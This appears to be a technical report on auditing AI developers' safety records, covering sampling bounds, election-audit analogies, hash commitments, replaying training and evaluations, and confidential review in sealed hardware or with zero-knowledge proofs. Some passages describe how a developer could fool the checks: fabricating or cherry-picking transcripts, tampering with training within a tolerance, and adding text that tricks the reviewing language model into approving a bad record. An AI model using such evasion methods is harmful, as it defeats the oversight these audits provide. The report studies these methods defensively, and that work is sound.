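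The table's upper bounds apply only if the auditor chose the sample size beforehand. An auditor who finds one failure will naturally want to open more records. If the next 200 are all good, the table gives an upper bound of 1.2% for one failure in 400, but that bound doesn't apply because the auditor extended the sample after seeing the failure. An auditor who keeps drawing until the bound looks acceptable gives a bad archive several chances to pass.

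For example, suppose that 1.5% of the records in a large archive are bad, and that the auditor passes the developer as soon as the table shows a bound of 1.5% or less. The developer passes after 200 records if none is bad, which happens 4.9% of the time. If the auditor looks again at 400 and 500 records, the total chance of passing rises to 6.3%. This increase is modest, but it would grow with more looks. *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (Ottoboni, Stark and colleagues, 2018) warns that an election audit that escalates in steps without allowing for the repeated looks can have a much larger risk than its stated one.

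*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) derives bounds that remain valid however often the auditor checks the results, for samples drawn, as here, from a finite set without repeats. In its example, an urn holds 650 green balls and 350 red ones. An observer draws one ball at a time and updates a range for the total number of each colour. After 61 balls the ranges no longer overlap, and the observer can stop and say with 95% confidence that most of the balls are green. If the observer continues, the ranges shrink to the exact totals at the thousandth ball. An auditor could use the same calculation for good and bad records and stop whenever the range was narrow enough. Because they allow early stopping, these bounds are somewhat wider than the table's at any given sample size.

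### Risk-limiting election audits

Election officials routinely use this statistical idea in risk-limiting audits. Lindeman and Stark define an audit's stated risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full hand count when the reported winner did not actually win, whether the cause was a software bug, fraud or anything else. If the limit is 10% and the reported outcome is wrong, there is at least a 90% chance of a full hand count, which then replaces the reported result. The risk limit applies only when the reported outcome is wrong, so it is not the chance that the final result is wrong, as people sometimes assume.

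The simplest version needs only the winner's name and vote share from the voting machines. If that share is 60%, the auditors allow a one-point margin for error and use 59%. They start with a score T = 1 and draw ballots at random. Each ballot for the reported winner multiplies T by 2 × 0.59, or 1.18, and each valid ballot for anybody else multiplies it by 2 × 0.41, or 0.82. T measures how much better the ballots fit the reported result than a tie. When T passes 9.9, the audit stops and the result stands. If T falls below 0.011, officials count every ballot by hand.

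Fourteen ballots in a row for the winner would bring T to 10.15 and end the audit. On average, the audit takes about 120 ballots if the winner really has 60% of the vote and about 3,860 if the winner has 52%, because a narrow lead is harder to tell from a tie. These averages hardly depend on the total number of ballots cast.

If voting machines record how they read each ballot, auditors can compare those readings with the paper and need to check fewer ballots. With a 10% risk limit and a lead of 5% of the ballots cast, they can stop after 96 ballots if they find no discrepancies. The requirement rises to 124 if the machine gave the winner a vote on one ballot where the voter had made no valid choice, and to 152 if it did so on two. A ballot that the machine gave to the winner but the voter had marked for the loser adds 140. Officials fix each increase in advance, in proportion to how much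 doubt the error casts on the result. In Merced County, California, in 2011, auditors calculated that they needed to check 198 of 7,120 ballots. All 198 matched, so they stopped.

Audits do sometimes reach the last step, a full count. In Georgia's 2020 presidential contest, the reported lead was only 0.3%, so an efficient audit required counting every ballot. According to VotingWorks' *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020), boards in all 159 counties counted just over five million ballots by hand between 11 and 19 November. The total number of votes differed from the machine count by about 0.1%. VotingWorks, the non-profit that supplied the audit software, stresses that the audit confirmed Joe Biden's win but not the exact margin.

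Small discrepancies are normal even in audits that officials regard as clean. Georgia's 2024 audit, which had a risk limit of 5%, found deviations in 61 of the 442 batches counted, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024). The audit still confirmed the outcome because the deviations were far too small to change it. In the US Senate race that Texas audited in November 2026, the winner led by nearly 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million, according to Houston Public Media. At that 12% margin, Lindeman and Stark's rule for comparing individual ballots would let auditors stop if the first 40 ballots showed no errors.

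### A stopping rule for safety records

An election audit tests the reported winner. A safety file has no reported winner, so somebody must supply a claim for the auditor to test in the same way. The rules could require the developer to claim, for example, that fewer than 2% of the 4,900 records outside the approvals class (fewer than 98) are bad.

The scoring rule needs only small changes. Suppose a careful developer would have about 0.2% bad records. The auditor starts with T = 1. Each good record multiplies T by 0.998/0.98, or about 1.018, and each bad one multiplies it by 0.002/0.02, or 0.1. The auditor accepts the claim when T reaches 20, which corresponds to a risk limit of 5%. For simplicity, the calculation assumes the auditor puts each record back after drawing it.

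| Bad records found so far | Records opened before the auditor can accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 165 |
| 1 | 293 |
| 2 | 420 |
| 3 | 548 |

After one failure, the developer must open about 128 more records. Two failures among the first few records bring T down to about 0.01, and under a lower limit like the one for ballots, the auditor would then open the whole class. A developer with only 0.2% bad records would face a full opening at most about 1% of the time. Each extension of the sample needs either a fresh random value or an opening order that the first value fixed for the whole class, so that neither side can choose which records come next.

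With a budget of 100 openings for this class, the auditor could not accept a 2% claim even if every sampled record were good. The auditor could accept a 3.5% claim, which requires 90 good records. Accepting the 2% claim would require opening at least 65 more records.

Narrowing the claim being audited can save far more work than refining the calculation. *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (Freestone, Leung and Vukcevic, 2026) describes audits that test whether a party won enough seats to govern, without certifying each seat, and that shift effort between seats as the evidence comes in. In simulations based partly on India's 2014 election, this cut the number of ballots examined by a factor of almost a thousand compared with certifying every seat the party reportedly won. A safety auditor might similarly test whether any model went into use without a passed evaluation, and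 leave the formatting of test logs to the developer's own staff. That test concerns only 100 approvals and the runs they cite.

Other parts of election practice do not carry over. An election's margin determines how many errors officials can ignore. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *November 5, 2024, Risk-Limiting Audit Report* did not treat seven vote discrepancies in 55 batches as a problem, since the largest changed the count by two votes. In a safety file, one bad approval can be a serious problem on its own, and no number of good test logs offsets it. The scoring rule therefore applies only to the routine classes, and a bad approval should lead straight to an investigation of that release.

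A full hand count also corrects an election, because it becomes the official result before anybody takes office. In 2026 Pennsylvania's counties had to finish their audit by 19 November and certify results by 23 November, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State. Opening every safety record from last quarter cannot undo a release that customers have been using for two months. A safety audit could work more like an election audit only if the developer committed to the records for a single release and waited for the auditor before releasing it.

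Unlike ballots, which voters mark, safety records are written by the developer being audited. Even with ballots, Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit "might be mere theater" if officials can't show that nobody altered, added or lost any, and they recommend checking the paper trail before relying on the sample. A Merkle root can show that nobody altered a record after the commitment, but not that the developer wrote it honestly or filed every record it should have.

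The full count is also much more work for safety records than for ballots. Counting a ballot takes seconds, and a machine can do much of the work. In Georgia's 2026 midterms, a firm checked all 4.2 million ballots and found 204 discrepancies, according to CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026). A program could check the dates and signatures on 4,900 safety records just as easily, but someone still has to read the records to judge whether the conclusions follow from the tests. At the auditor's usual pace of 200 records a quarter, that would take about six years. The rules therefore need a deadline, and if it passes before T reaches 20, the auditor should report that it could not confirm the developer's claim.

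## Opening the selected records and checking what they say

The bounds in the previous section depend on how many bad records the auditor counts. To get that count, the auditor checks each selected record in three ways. First, a program checks whether the record is the one the developer committed, which takes milliseconds and gives a definite answer. The auditor then compares the record's contents with the developer's own safety framework, and finally with evidence from outside the record. These two comparisons take nearly all of the auditor's time, and neither is ever complete.

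### One approval, step by step

Suppose the developer's framework allows a release only if the model has scored below 20% on a biological-weapons evaluation and the chief safety officer has signed. The auditor opens approval 37, which let customers use a new model from 14 May. The record's hash and inclusion proof reproduce the published root, so the text is what the developer committed to. The auditor still has to read the record to learn whether the release followed the rules.

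| Question | Where the auditor looks | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Did staff run the test? | The run that the approval cites by its hash | The approval cites no run |
| Did they test the released model? | The hash of the model's weights in both records | Staff tested an earlier version |
| Did the test come before the decision? | The dates of both records and the link between them | Approval on 10 May, test on 12 May |
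| Did the score meet the threshold? | The framework version in force on that day | A score of 24% |
| Did the right person sign? | The signature and the list of authorised staff | A product manager signed |

The auditor can answer most of these questions only by reading the test record, which the random draw may not have selected. The rules should therefore require the developer to open every record that a selected record cites and provide an inclusion proof for each, under the same root or an earlier one. The auditor should leave these extra records out of the statistics, along with any others not drawn at random.

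If the framework is too vague to settle a question, for example because it asks only for "appropriate senior approval", the auditor should report the record separately rather than pass it. Otherwise, a developer could reduce its recorded failures by writing looser rules.

Before counting a breach, the auditor should let the developer reply. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors without letting them unduly influence the conclusions. The commitment makes this limit easier to enforce. The developer can support its reply by opening another committed record, such as a note that let a deputy sign while the chief safety officer was away. A note that first appears after the draw should carry much less weight.

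### When the developer does not open a record

Financial auditors have the same problem when an invoice is missing. Under the PCAOB standard on sampling, auditors testing a control, such as a rule that a manager must approve each payment, should ordinarily count an item they cannot examine as a deviation (a breach of the control) unless a suitable alternative procedure works. When they test amounts of money, they can leave an item unexamined if treating it as misstated would not change their conclusion. Otherwise they should consider other ways to get the evidence. They should also consider whether the reason for the gap affects the risk of fraud or casts doubt on the integrity of managers or employees. An amendment that takes effect on 15 December 2026 leaves these rules unchanged.

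Safety approvals and test logs resemble controls, so the stricter rule fits them better. It also keeps the sampling arithmetic valid. If the auditor excused every missing record, a developer could refuse to open the bad ones and never fail. If the auditor excused just one per audit, a developer with 25 bad records among the 5,000 would pass 74% of audits instead of 36%, because another 38% of samples contain exactly one bad record.

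An honest developer that had accidentally lost 5 of its 5,000 records would be unable to open at least one selected record in about 18% of audits. Any missing record counts towards the upper bound like any other bad record, but the auditor doesn't have to treat it as fraud. The developer can reduce the risk by backing up its records and salts.

A late opening should also count as a failure. The delay gives the developer time to edit related uncommitted material, such as raw logs and emails, or to agree on a story with staff, even though it can't rewrite the committed record. The auditor should still read the late record, since its contents may show why it was late.

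Sometimes a check fails because of the auditor. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for checking AI training that rejects the provider's work if the provider fails to open a record, but reports an inconclusive result if the auditor's own program fails. A safety audit needs the same distinction, and the auditor should repeat an inconclusive check rather than drop the record from the sample.

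### Deletion and legal privilege

A developer may have a lawful reason for not opening a record, since data protection law may require it to delete personal data, such as a user's conversation in an incident report. The developer can prepare by hashing the personal data separately, with a separate salt, and putting only that hash in the main record. If it later deletes the data and the salt, the rest of the record still opens normally, and nobody can use the hash to check guesses at the deleted text.

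Each deletion should produce its own record, a deletion notice that gives the number of the affected record, the legal ground and the name of the person who ordered it. The developer has to publish or commit this notice before the draw. A selected record that is deleted after the draw counts as bad. The auditor can open every deletion notice, as with release approvals, so that a developer cannot quietly delete awkward records.

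Legal privilege is easier to abuse. In many countries a company may withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, so a developer could copy a lawyer into every risk assessment and claim that they are all privileged. The rules can require staff to keep legal advice in a separate document, so that the auditor can still read the scores, dates and signatures. They can also require the developer to mark privileged records in a hashed field before the commitment, so that it cannot wait until a record is drawn to claim privilege.

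An independent lawyer can read any selected record with this mark and decide whether the claim is valid. If the claim is invalid, the developer must open the record or fail the audit. If it is valid, the auditor can follow the PCAOB's approach to unexamined items and calculate the result twice, counting the record first as good and then as bad. With 199 good records and one that remains closed, the upper bound on the share of bad records is 1.5% if the closed record is good and 2.4% if it is bad. The auditor needs other evidence only if that difference would change the conclusion.

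### Genuine records with false contents

The hash check cannot expose a record that was already false when the developer committed it. Suppose the new model failed the biological evaluation with a score of 24%, but staff recorded a passing score of 18% before the quarter closed. The auditor would see the passing score with the right dates and signature. According to the PCAOB standard, auditors may fail to recognise misstatements in documents they examine, even if they examine all of them.

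To detect a false score, the auditor needs evidence that the person who changed it did not also control.

| Entry in the record | Evidence to compare | Who could have falsified that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff ran the test on 3 May | Job logs from the computing cluster | Engineers with access to the logs |
| Outside experts graded the answers | The experts' invoices and own notes | The experts |
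| The pass mark was 20% | An earlier public timestamp | The timestamping service |
| Customers had no access before 14 May | Customers' own usage records | The customers |

The model's transcripts are usually the most useful evidence. If the developer committed to all 250 transcripts from the run, the auditor can draw 20 at random and regrade them. Staff would have had to change the grades of 15 transcripts to turn 24% into 18%. A sample of 20 would include at least one of those 15 transcripts with probability 0.72, and a sample of 40 with probability 0.93.

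Regrading fails if staff invented the transcripts or produced them with a weaker model, because the auditor would grade the fabricated answers and reach the same fabricated score. *Frontier AI Auditing* ranks audits by how little they depend on the company's word. At the highest level, auditors could rule out materially significant deception, but the paper says this is not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Re-execution, in which the auditor runs the computation again and compares the result with the record, is the strongest available check on the contents of a test record.

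### Replaying training steps

Two recent systems check outsourced training by re-executing parts of it. In both, a customer pays a provider to fine-tune a model (train an existing model further on the customer's data) and wants to know whether the provider did the work as agreed. The provider commits to its records, and an auditor replays a randomly selected part of them.

In REPLAYAUDIT, the provider writes a salted record for each training step. The record contains hashes of the training state before and after the step, a hash of the data used, the loss (a measure of the model's error) and the size of the change to the weights. Every few steps the provider also saves a complete copy of the training state, called a checkpoint. After the draw, the auditor restores the nearest earlier checkpoint and repeats the training up to the selected step. The result must match the record to the last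 bit.

Xia and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters for 100 steps and planting three faults. The draw selected ten steps, two of which were faulty. The auditor's program accepted the first seven, then rejected step 35, where the provider had reported a change of zero but the replay gave 0.085. It stopped there after about 145 seconds; the training had taken 363 seconds. Separate checks of the other two faults, a false loss and a skipped update, rejected both.

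REPLAYAUDIT ranks steps by how unusual their reported figures are and takes most of its sample from the top 15%. In tests on a smaller model, Xia and colleagues chose sample sizes that gave at least a 90% chance of selecting a planted fault. They knew where the faults were when they set these sizes, which a real auditor would not. When the provider had quadrupled the learning rate at five or ten steps, the ranking cut the median audit time by 49% or 67% compared with equal sampling. When the provider had skipped five updates, none of them ranked in the top 15%, and the audit took 38% longer.

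A provider can defeat the ranking by reporting smooth figures for its bad steps. In a simulation of this on a 200-step run, the auditor needed 92 samples for a 90% chance of selecting a fault, compared with 74 under equal sampling. Providers could manipulate suspicion scores for safety records in the same way.

Exact replay requires the provider to use slower, deterministic calculations. Together with the record-keeping, these added 13% to 50% to training time for the 7-billion-parameter model, depending on the length of the training texts. Hashing and committing accounted for less than one percentage point of the increase.

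*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) allows for the slightly different results that different chips produce. The provider saves its training state at fixed intervals and publishes a Merkle root over the saved states on a blockchain. A committee then replays randomly selected intervals and compares gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight changes. It rejects an interval if the differences exceed a tolerance set beforehand using honest runs on several kinds of chip.

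In the main tests, Su and colleagues tampered with 200 of 1,000 training intervals by dropping a tenth of each batch of data, reusing old gradients, calculating at lower precision or altering the data. The check rejected every tampered interval and no honest one. But with a tolerance set on a different dataset, the check wrongly rejected up to 1.1% of honest intervals.

They also tested an attacker who knows the tolerance and changes the model as much as it allows. With no check in place, the attacker switched 86 of 100 chosen answers in a 4-billion-parameter language model, but switched none when kept within the tolerance. Testing the finished model might not have revealed the manipulation. In an image classifier, the same kind of attack succeeded on all ten chosen targets, but overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

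Su and colleagues estimate that OVIG adds 14.3% to the computation of a million-step run if a committee of five replays 25 of 500 intervals. Their perfect detection rate applies only to the intervals the committee replays. If a provider tampers with one of the 500, the committee has a 5% chance of selecting it, so the scheme relies on a deposit that a cheating provider would lose.

| | REPLAYAUDIT | OVIG |
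|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The same type of chip and the same software as the provider | Different chips, after calibration |
| Disclosure | The auditor sees the model, checkpoints and training data | The committee sees the saved states and training data, with no privacy protection |
| Trust | The auditor does not collude with the provider | Most of the committee is honest, and so is whoever sets the tolerance |
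| What it can miss | Harmful data that the provider committed and then used as declared | Changes too small to exceed the tolerance, and attacks on the optimiser's saved state |

The REPLAYAUDIT prototype also draws its sample with the auditor's own random numbers, not a public beacon. Neither team tested a model close to frontier size, and the largest model in the replay tests had 14 billion parameters. In a safety audit, the most natural use would be to check a record of safety training, such as a record that staff trained a model to refuse certain requests. But the auditor would need access to the model and the training data, which developers guard closely.

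### Rerunning an evaluation

An evaluation takes less computation to repeat than training because the weights do not change, but the same model can give different answers to the same question. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model received one prompt 1,000 times, always chose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), and produced 80 different outputs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can vary with the load on the server.

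DiFR avoids this problem by checking the logged answer instead of generating a new one. The auditor runs the transcript through a trusted copy of the model and calculates which token the copy would have chosen at each position, given the same preceding text and random seed. If the provider used the right model and settings, more than 98% of tokens match. The method distinguishes a compressed 4-bit version of the model from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Checking can run three to five times faster than generating because the model processes the whole transcript at once.

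This would help a safety auditor detect transcripts that staff had invented or produced with another model. The auditor would need the weights, the seed, the sampling settings and a set of trusted outputs that show how much mismatch is normal, so developers should include the seed and settings among the hashed fields. Small deviations are harder to detect when the auditor uses different chips. For one model, Karvonen and colleagues had trouble detecting a slight change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are.

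A match also doesn't prove that the developer reported its first attempt. Unless the rules fixed the seed in advance, staff could run a test with 50 different seeds and keep the transcripts they liked best. If the model used tools during the test, the auditor can feed in the tools' logged outputs but has to trust that they are genuine.

If the developer kept no seeds, the auditor has to run the whole test again and compare the scores. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between identical runs. They ran each of 12 combinations of model, software and settings ten times on 500 coding tasks. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not help.

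Suppose a test's score varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about what Bjarnason and colleagues found. The difference between an honestly recorded score and one rerun then has a standard deviation of 2.1 points and exceeds 4.2 points about one time in 20. Averaging ten reruns only narrows that margin to about 3.1 points, because the recorded score is itself one noisy run. One rerun would probably expose a score of 24% that staff had reported as 18%. It would not expose a score of 21% reported as 19%, although that change would move it below the 20% threshold.

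Results on single tasks are even less repeatable than total scores. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that over five identical runs of one coding agent, the overall score had a standard deviation of just under 1 point on a 100-point scale, yet 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), total scores varied by 0.6 to 3.9 points between runs, while results on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average. Some systems are much steadier. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra got identical scores in all five runs on 48 of 50 computer-use tasks. An auditor should therefore measure the normal variation for the model and test in question before treating a mismatch as evidence of falsification.

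The framework also has to state how many attempts the model gets. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. If the framework sets the threshold for a dangerous capability at 40% but doesn't specify the number of attempts, the developer can choose a figure below the threshold, and the auditor can't call that a breach.

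Developers can make their tests easier to rerun. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) cites an Anthropic evaluation that used a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents so that others could reproduce it. It also finds that developers typically publish too little for an independent researcher to rerun their safety evaluations. OpenAI's framework provides for independent third-party evaluation only if the company decides that a deployment warrants it, and then only "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the framework at 25% on third-party replication.

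An auditor cannot rerun a human judgement, such as the conclusion that a score of 18% leaves an acceptable risk. The auditor can instead give the same evidence to an outside expert, without revealing the developer's conclusion, and compare the two opinions. One disagreement proves little because experts often disagree. But if the developer's staff are more lenient than the outside experts in 15 of 18 assessments, the auditor has good reason to ask why. Trials with human volunteers are also hard to repeat, so the auditor may have to interview participants or examine their original answers.

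### How long 200 records take

Nobody has published a time sheet for such an audit, but the time can be roughly estimated. Suppose the auditor opens all 100 approvals and a random 100 of the other 4,900 records. On average, the random sample will include about 82 evaluation runs, and the other 18 records will be a mix of risk assessments, exceptions and incident reports.

Reading transcripts takes a large share of the time. The 60,000 runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected contain 1.88 million tool calls (actions such as opening a file or running a command), about 31 per run. If the model's transcripts are about as long and a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each call, reading 20 transcripts takes about three and a half hours. The other times in the table are guesses.

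| Task | Records | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the hash and proof | 200 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Compare the record with the framework | 200 | 0.25 | 50 |
| Trace an approval to the tests and assessments it cites | 100 | 3 | 300 |
| Regrade 20 transcripts from a run | 82 | 3.5 | 287 |
| Check an assessment, exception or incident report with staff and outside evidence | 18 | 4 | 72 |
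| Rerun a test | 10 | 8 | 80 |

The total is about 790 hours, or 20 working weeks for one person, so two auditors could finish within the quarter. This excludes time for disputes and writing the report. If approvals took one hour each instead of three, the total would fall to about 590 hours. An AI system could read the transcripts faster, possibly inside sealed hardware that keeps them confidential, but the auditor would first have to test how well it spots bad records.

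Reruns take a lot of time. If staff had fabricated 25 of the developer's 4,000 evaluation runs in a way that only a rerun could expose, ten reruns would have a 0.06 probability of including at least one of them. Rerunning all 82 opened runs would raise that probability to 0.40 but add nearly 580 hours of work, at eight hours per rerun. Much of that work is likely to be rebuilding the test environment, so the developer could reduce it by saving a working copy of each environment with the record.

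## What the commitment and the openings reveal, and how to limit it

The records that take an auditor 790 hours to read are often the ones a developer least wants outsiders to see, such as biological evaluation results for an unreleased model. The developer also reveals some information earlier, when it publishes the root of its commitment.

### What the published statement reveals

The root is a meaningless string, but the signed statement containing it gives the number of records, the size of each class and the times of the first and last record. If the number of release approvals rises from 60 in one quarter to 100 in the next, a competitor can guess that the developer is preparing several launches. Daily roots would reveal more, since a burst of new records in one week suggests a release is near.

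If the statement also gave the number of incident reports, journalists would ask why there were 12 in the spring and 40 in the summer. The public might reasonably want that number, but a developer that expects bad headlines has a reason to write up fewer incidents, and missing reports would harm the audit more than an unpublished count. The developer could give the class sizes only to the auditor, but then outsiders could not repeat the draw, because the drawing program needs those sizes.

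Opened records also reveal the pace of work if the tree lists records in the order staff wrote them. If record 1,200 is dated 31 January and record 3,900 is dated 14 February, staff wrote about 2,700 records in those two weeks. The developer can prevent this by shuffling the records within each class before building the tree.

All SHA-256 hashes have the same length, so the leaves don't reveal how long the records are. But if the developer stored encrypted copies of the files with someone else, the sizes of those copies would reveal it. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) raises this problem for medical audit trails, where a large entry may mean that a patient had a scan, and proposes making every entry the same size.

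### Guessing a record from its hash

Suppose the developer left out the salts, and each evaluation record contained only a model name, a date and the word "passed" or "failed". With 1,000 possible models, 365 dates and two outcomes, there are 730,000 possible records. An outsider who knows the format can use a laptop to hash them all in about a second and look for matches among the published leaves. Every match reveals a complete record, even if the developer never opened it.

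Publishing only the root does not prevent this, because each inclusion proof contains hashes of records that stay closed. The first sibling hash is the leaf of the neighbouring record, which the auditor could guess in the same way. The next covers two records, which together have 730,000 × 730,000 possible values, or about 530 billion. A graphics card that computes ten billion hashes a second could try them all in under a minute. The one after that covers four records, and the same card would need about 900,000 years to try every combination. An audit that opened 200 unsalted records could therefore expose up to 600 others, three for each record opened.

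A random 128-bit salt in each leaf stops the attack. Even an outsider who knows everything in the record except whether it says "passed" or "failed" would have to try about 3 × 10^38 salts for each version. The commitment is then hiding, which *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* defines as leaking nothing about the committed message.

Each record needs its own salt. If the developer used one salt for the whole quarter, the first opening would disclose it, and the auditor could then test guesses about the unopened records against their commitments. Deriving all the salts from one secret, as NoCherry does, is safe as long as each opened salt reveals nothing about the secret. But anyone who stole the secret could test guesses against every record the developer had committed with it.

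A salted hash hides a record only because there are too many possible salts to search. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) instead uses Pedersen commitments, which rely on elliptic curves and hide data even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. But a developer with a large enough quantum computer could open the same Pedersen commitment to two different records. Salted hashes suit audits better because an audit depends on the developer being unable to do that.

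### Hiding the number of records

The developer can hide how many records it has by publishing a root every day, even on days with no records, and adding dummy entries so that every tree is the same size. A dummy is a leaf made from a salt and a standard text such as "empty", and outsiders can't tell it from any other leaf. If the busiest day of the quarter produced about 400 records, trees of 512 leaves would be large enough. Over 91 days the developer would commit to 46,592 leaves, of which 5,000 would be real records.

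A sample of 200 leaves would then contain only about 21 real records, so the auditor has to keep drawing, in an order fixed by the beacon's value, until it has 200 real records. That takes about 1,860 openings, but a computer can check a dummy in milliseconds. Each real record still has a 4% chance of selection. The auditor can use the share of dummies to estimate the number of real records to within about 7%, so the padding hides the volume from the public but not from the auditor.

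Companies that run many AI agents have more sensitive information to protect. If a developer committed each agent's log as it was written, the total volume of commitments would show how much work it gives to AI systems. A drop at night or on weekends would show how much the agents depend on employees being at work. Commitments of constant size on a fixed schedule hide both patterns. They could still leak information in unforeseen ways, which is a greater concern with a commitment every few milliseconds than with one root per quarter.

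Padding also makes it easier to plant spare records. A developer could commit two versions of the same approval, one signed before the test and one after, and later open whichever helped its case. Nobody would notice a few extra leaves among 41,592 dummies. The random draw would select any one spare only 4% of the time, so the auditor should be wary of a record the developer volunteers in its own defence.

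### What the openings expose

In a plain draw, the auditor sees 4% of the records each quarter. If each quarter has its own committed set, the auditor has seen 4% of the year's 20,000 records by December. The share grows if the auditor samples the same set repeatedly, with a fresh random value each time. The expected share is 1 − 0.96^4, or about 15%, after four draws and about half after seventeen.

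The more records an auditor sees, the more likely they are to find a bad one. For a given number of bad records, that chance depends only on the share of the set the auditor has seen, not on the number of draws. The four draws together expose about 750 records and have a 0.98 probability of finding at least one of 25 bad ones, the same as a single draw of 750.

The auditor sees a larger share of the records than the sampling rate, because the developer must also open every record that a selected record cites. Suppose the auditor opens all 100 approvals and 100 other records, and each approval cites five evaluation runs and a risk assessment. The auditor could then see up to 800 records, or 16% of the set. These would include the file on every release, the material a competitor would most want.

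To improve detection without exposing more, the developer and auditor have to reduce what the auditor learns from each record.

### Opening parts of a record

The developer can hash each field of a record with its own salt, as it would deletable personal data, and combine the hashes into the record's leaf. It can then open the dates, the model's hash and the signature while keeping the dangerous answers from a biological test closed. The auditor uses the hashes of the closed fields to recompute the leaf. Racioppi's *Mandato* similarly commits separately to the sensitive values in an agent's actions, so that an operator can disclose them later without storing personal data in bulk.

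A closed field may contain the one sentence that matters, such as a note that staff left out 40 failed answers before calculating the score. The rules therefore have to say before the commitment which fields may stay closed at first, and the auditor needs the right to open them in some cases. One way is to disclose the records in stages:

| Stage | What the auditor sees | Which records |
|---|---|---|
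| 1 | Dates, model hash, signatory, links to other records | All 200 |
| 2 | Scores, thresholds, reasons for the decision | All approvals and exceptions, and any record with a discrepancy in stage 1 |
| 3 | Transcripts and graders' notes | 40 records chosen by a new random value, and any that still look wrong |

If the developer refuses at any stage, the record counts as bad. The new random value prevents the developer from knowing in stage 1 which records will need convincing transcripts. Like any lighter check, staging can miss faults, because a fault that shows only in the transcripts goes undetected unless its record reaches stage 3.

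A developer could also delay an opening. The record of a test on an unreleased product might stay closed until a year after the launch, when it has lost most of its commercial value. The commitment still prevents changes, but the auditor learns of any breach later, and the developer has to keep the salts safe for longer.

### Who sees the opened records

The simplest protection is to open records only to an auditor bound by a duty of confidence. The public can still check the root, the random value and the list of selected positions, and the auditor can publish a signed result for each position. But the public has to trust the auditor's reading of the records, and the developer has to trust the auditor's staff and computers to keep them confidential.

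In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues doubt that such an arbiter is practical for AI companies. The arbiter would need access to trade secrets, deep knowledge of how companies train models, and strong security, and in many cases the two sides would not find a candidate they both trust. Frontier developers have given METR and Redwood access, so the objection no longer holds in every case, but it still applies to the most sensitive files.

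### Review inside sealed hardware

The developer and auditor could replace the human reader with a program running in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor whose memory neither of them can read, even if one of them owns the computer. The hardware computes a cryptographic hash of the program at launch and signs the hash, so an outsider can check that exactly the agreed program is running.

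An open-source prototype of such an "auditor in a box" appeared in 2026. Both sides agree on and sign a plan made up of computer code and instructions for an openly available language model. They send encrypted data to the box, which runs the plan and releases only the agreed output. In one example, a user uploads her chat messages, and an AI company may learn only what share of them concern work. If the last step of a plan is ordinary code that returns a single yes or no, a run can release at most one bit, whatever the language model does.

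In a safety audit, the box could first check each record's hash and inclusion proof against the published root, so that the developer can't substitute clean records. It could then read all 5,000 records instead of a sample, because reading them inside the box exposes nothing, and give the auditor a list of suspicious ones to open. Suppose the model recognises 80% of bad records and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If the set contains one bad approval, the chance of finding it rises from 4% to 80%, and the auditor opens about 50 good records.

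These figures assume that nobody tries to fool the model. Because the model is openly available, the developer can test a bad record on its own copy before making the commitment, and rewrite the record until it passes or add text that tricks the model into approving it. The prototype's designers suggest letting the plan authorise several models and having the box pick one at random when it runs. In an audit, the beacon could make this choice after the commitment. The designers also propose that each side place its own secret filter in front of the model to catch manipulated text.

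The model will also make mistakes. The design addresses these with an appeals process, in which the developer submits further evidence to the box and the box logs every attempt in a public ledger. If a company's excuse succeeded on the twentieth version, the ledger would also show the nineteen that failed. The design has no similar remedy for other problems. Attackers have extracted secrets from this kind of hardware by measuring side effects such as timing. Even a capable model may lack the context to judge a record, such as knowledge of how the company assigns its computers.

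The prototype is only a demonstration. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see both sides' data, a restart may erase the plans, and nobody with a motive to break it has tested it.

### Proving a rule without showing the record

A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer prove that a hidden record meets a rule. The auditor knows the root and the rule, while only the developer knows the record, its salt and the sibling hashes. For example, the developer can prove that it knows a record at position 37 under the root, and that the record's test date is earlier than its approval date. The auditor checks the proof in a fraction of a second without learning either date.

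To make such a proof, the developer's software turns the rule into equations. The arithmetic works like a clock with p hours, where p is a prime number with over 70 digits, so every number wraps around at p. For the dates, let d be the approval day minus the test day. The software has to find 16 numbers b0 to b15 such that

- each b × (b − 1) = 0, which forces each b to be 0 or 1, and
- b0 + 2 × b1 + 4 × b2 + … + 32,768 × b15 = d.

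If staff ran the test on 3 May and signed the approval on 14 May, then d is 11, and the equations have a solution because 11 = 8 + 2 + 1. If the test came two days after the approval, d is −2, which wraps around to p − 2. That is larger than 65,535, the largest number that 16 binary digits can represent, so no solution exists and the developer cannot make a valid proof.

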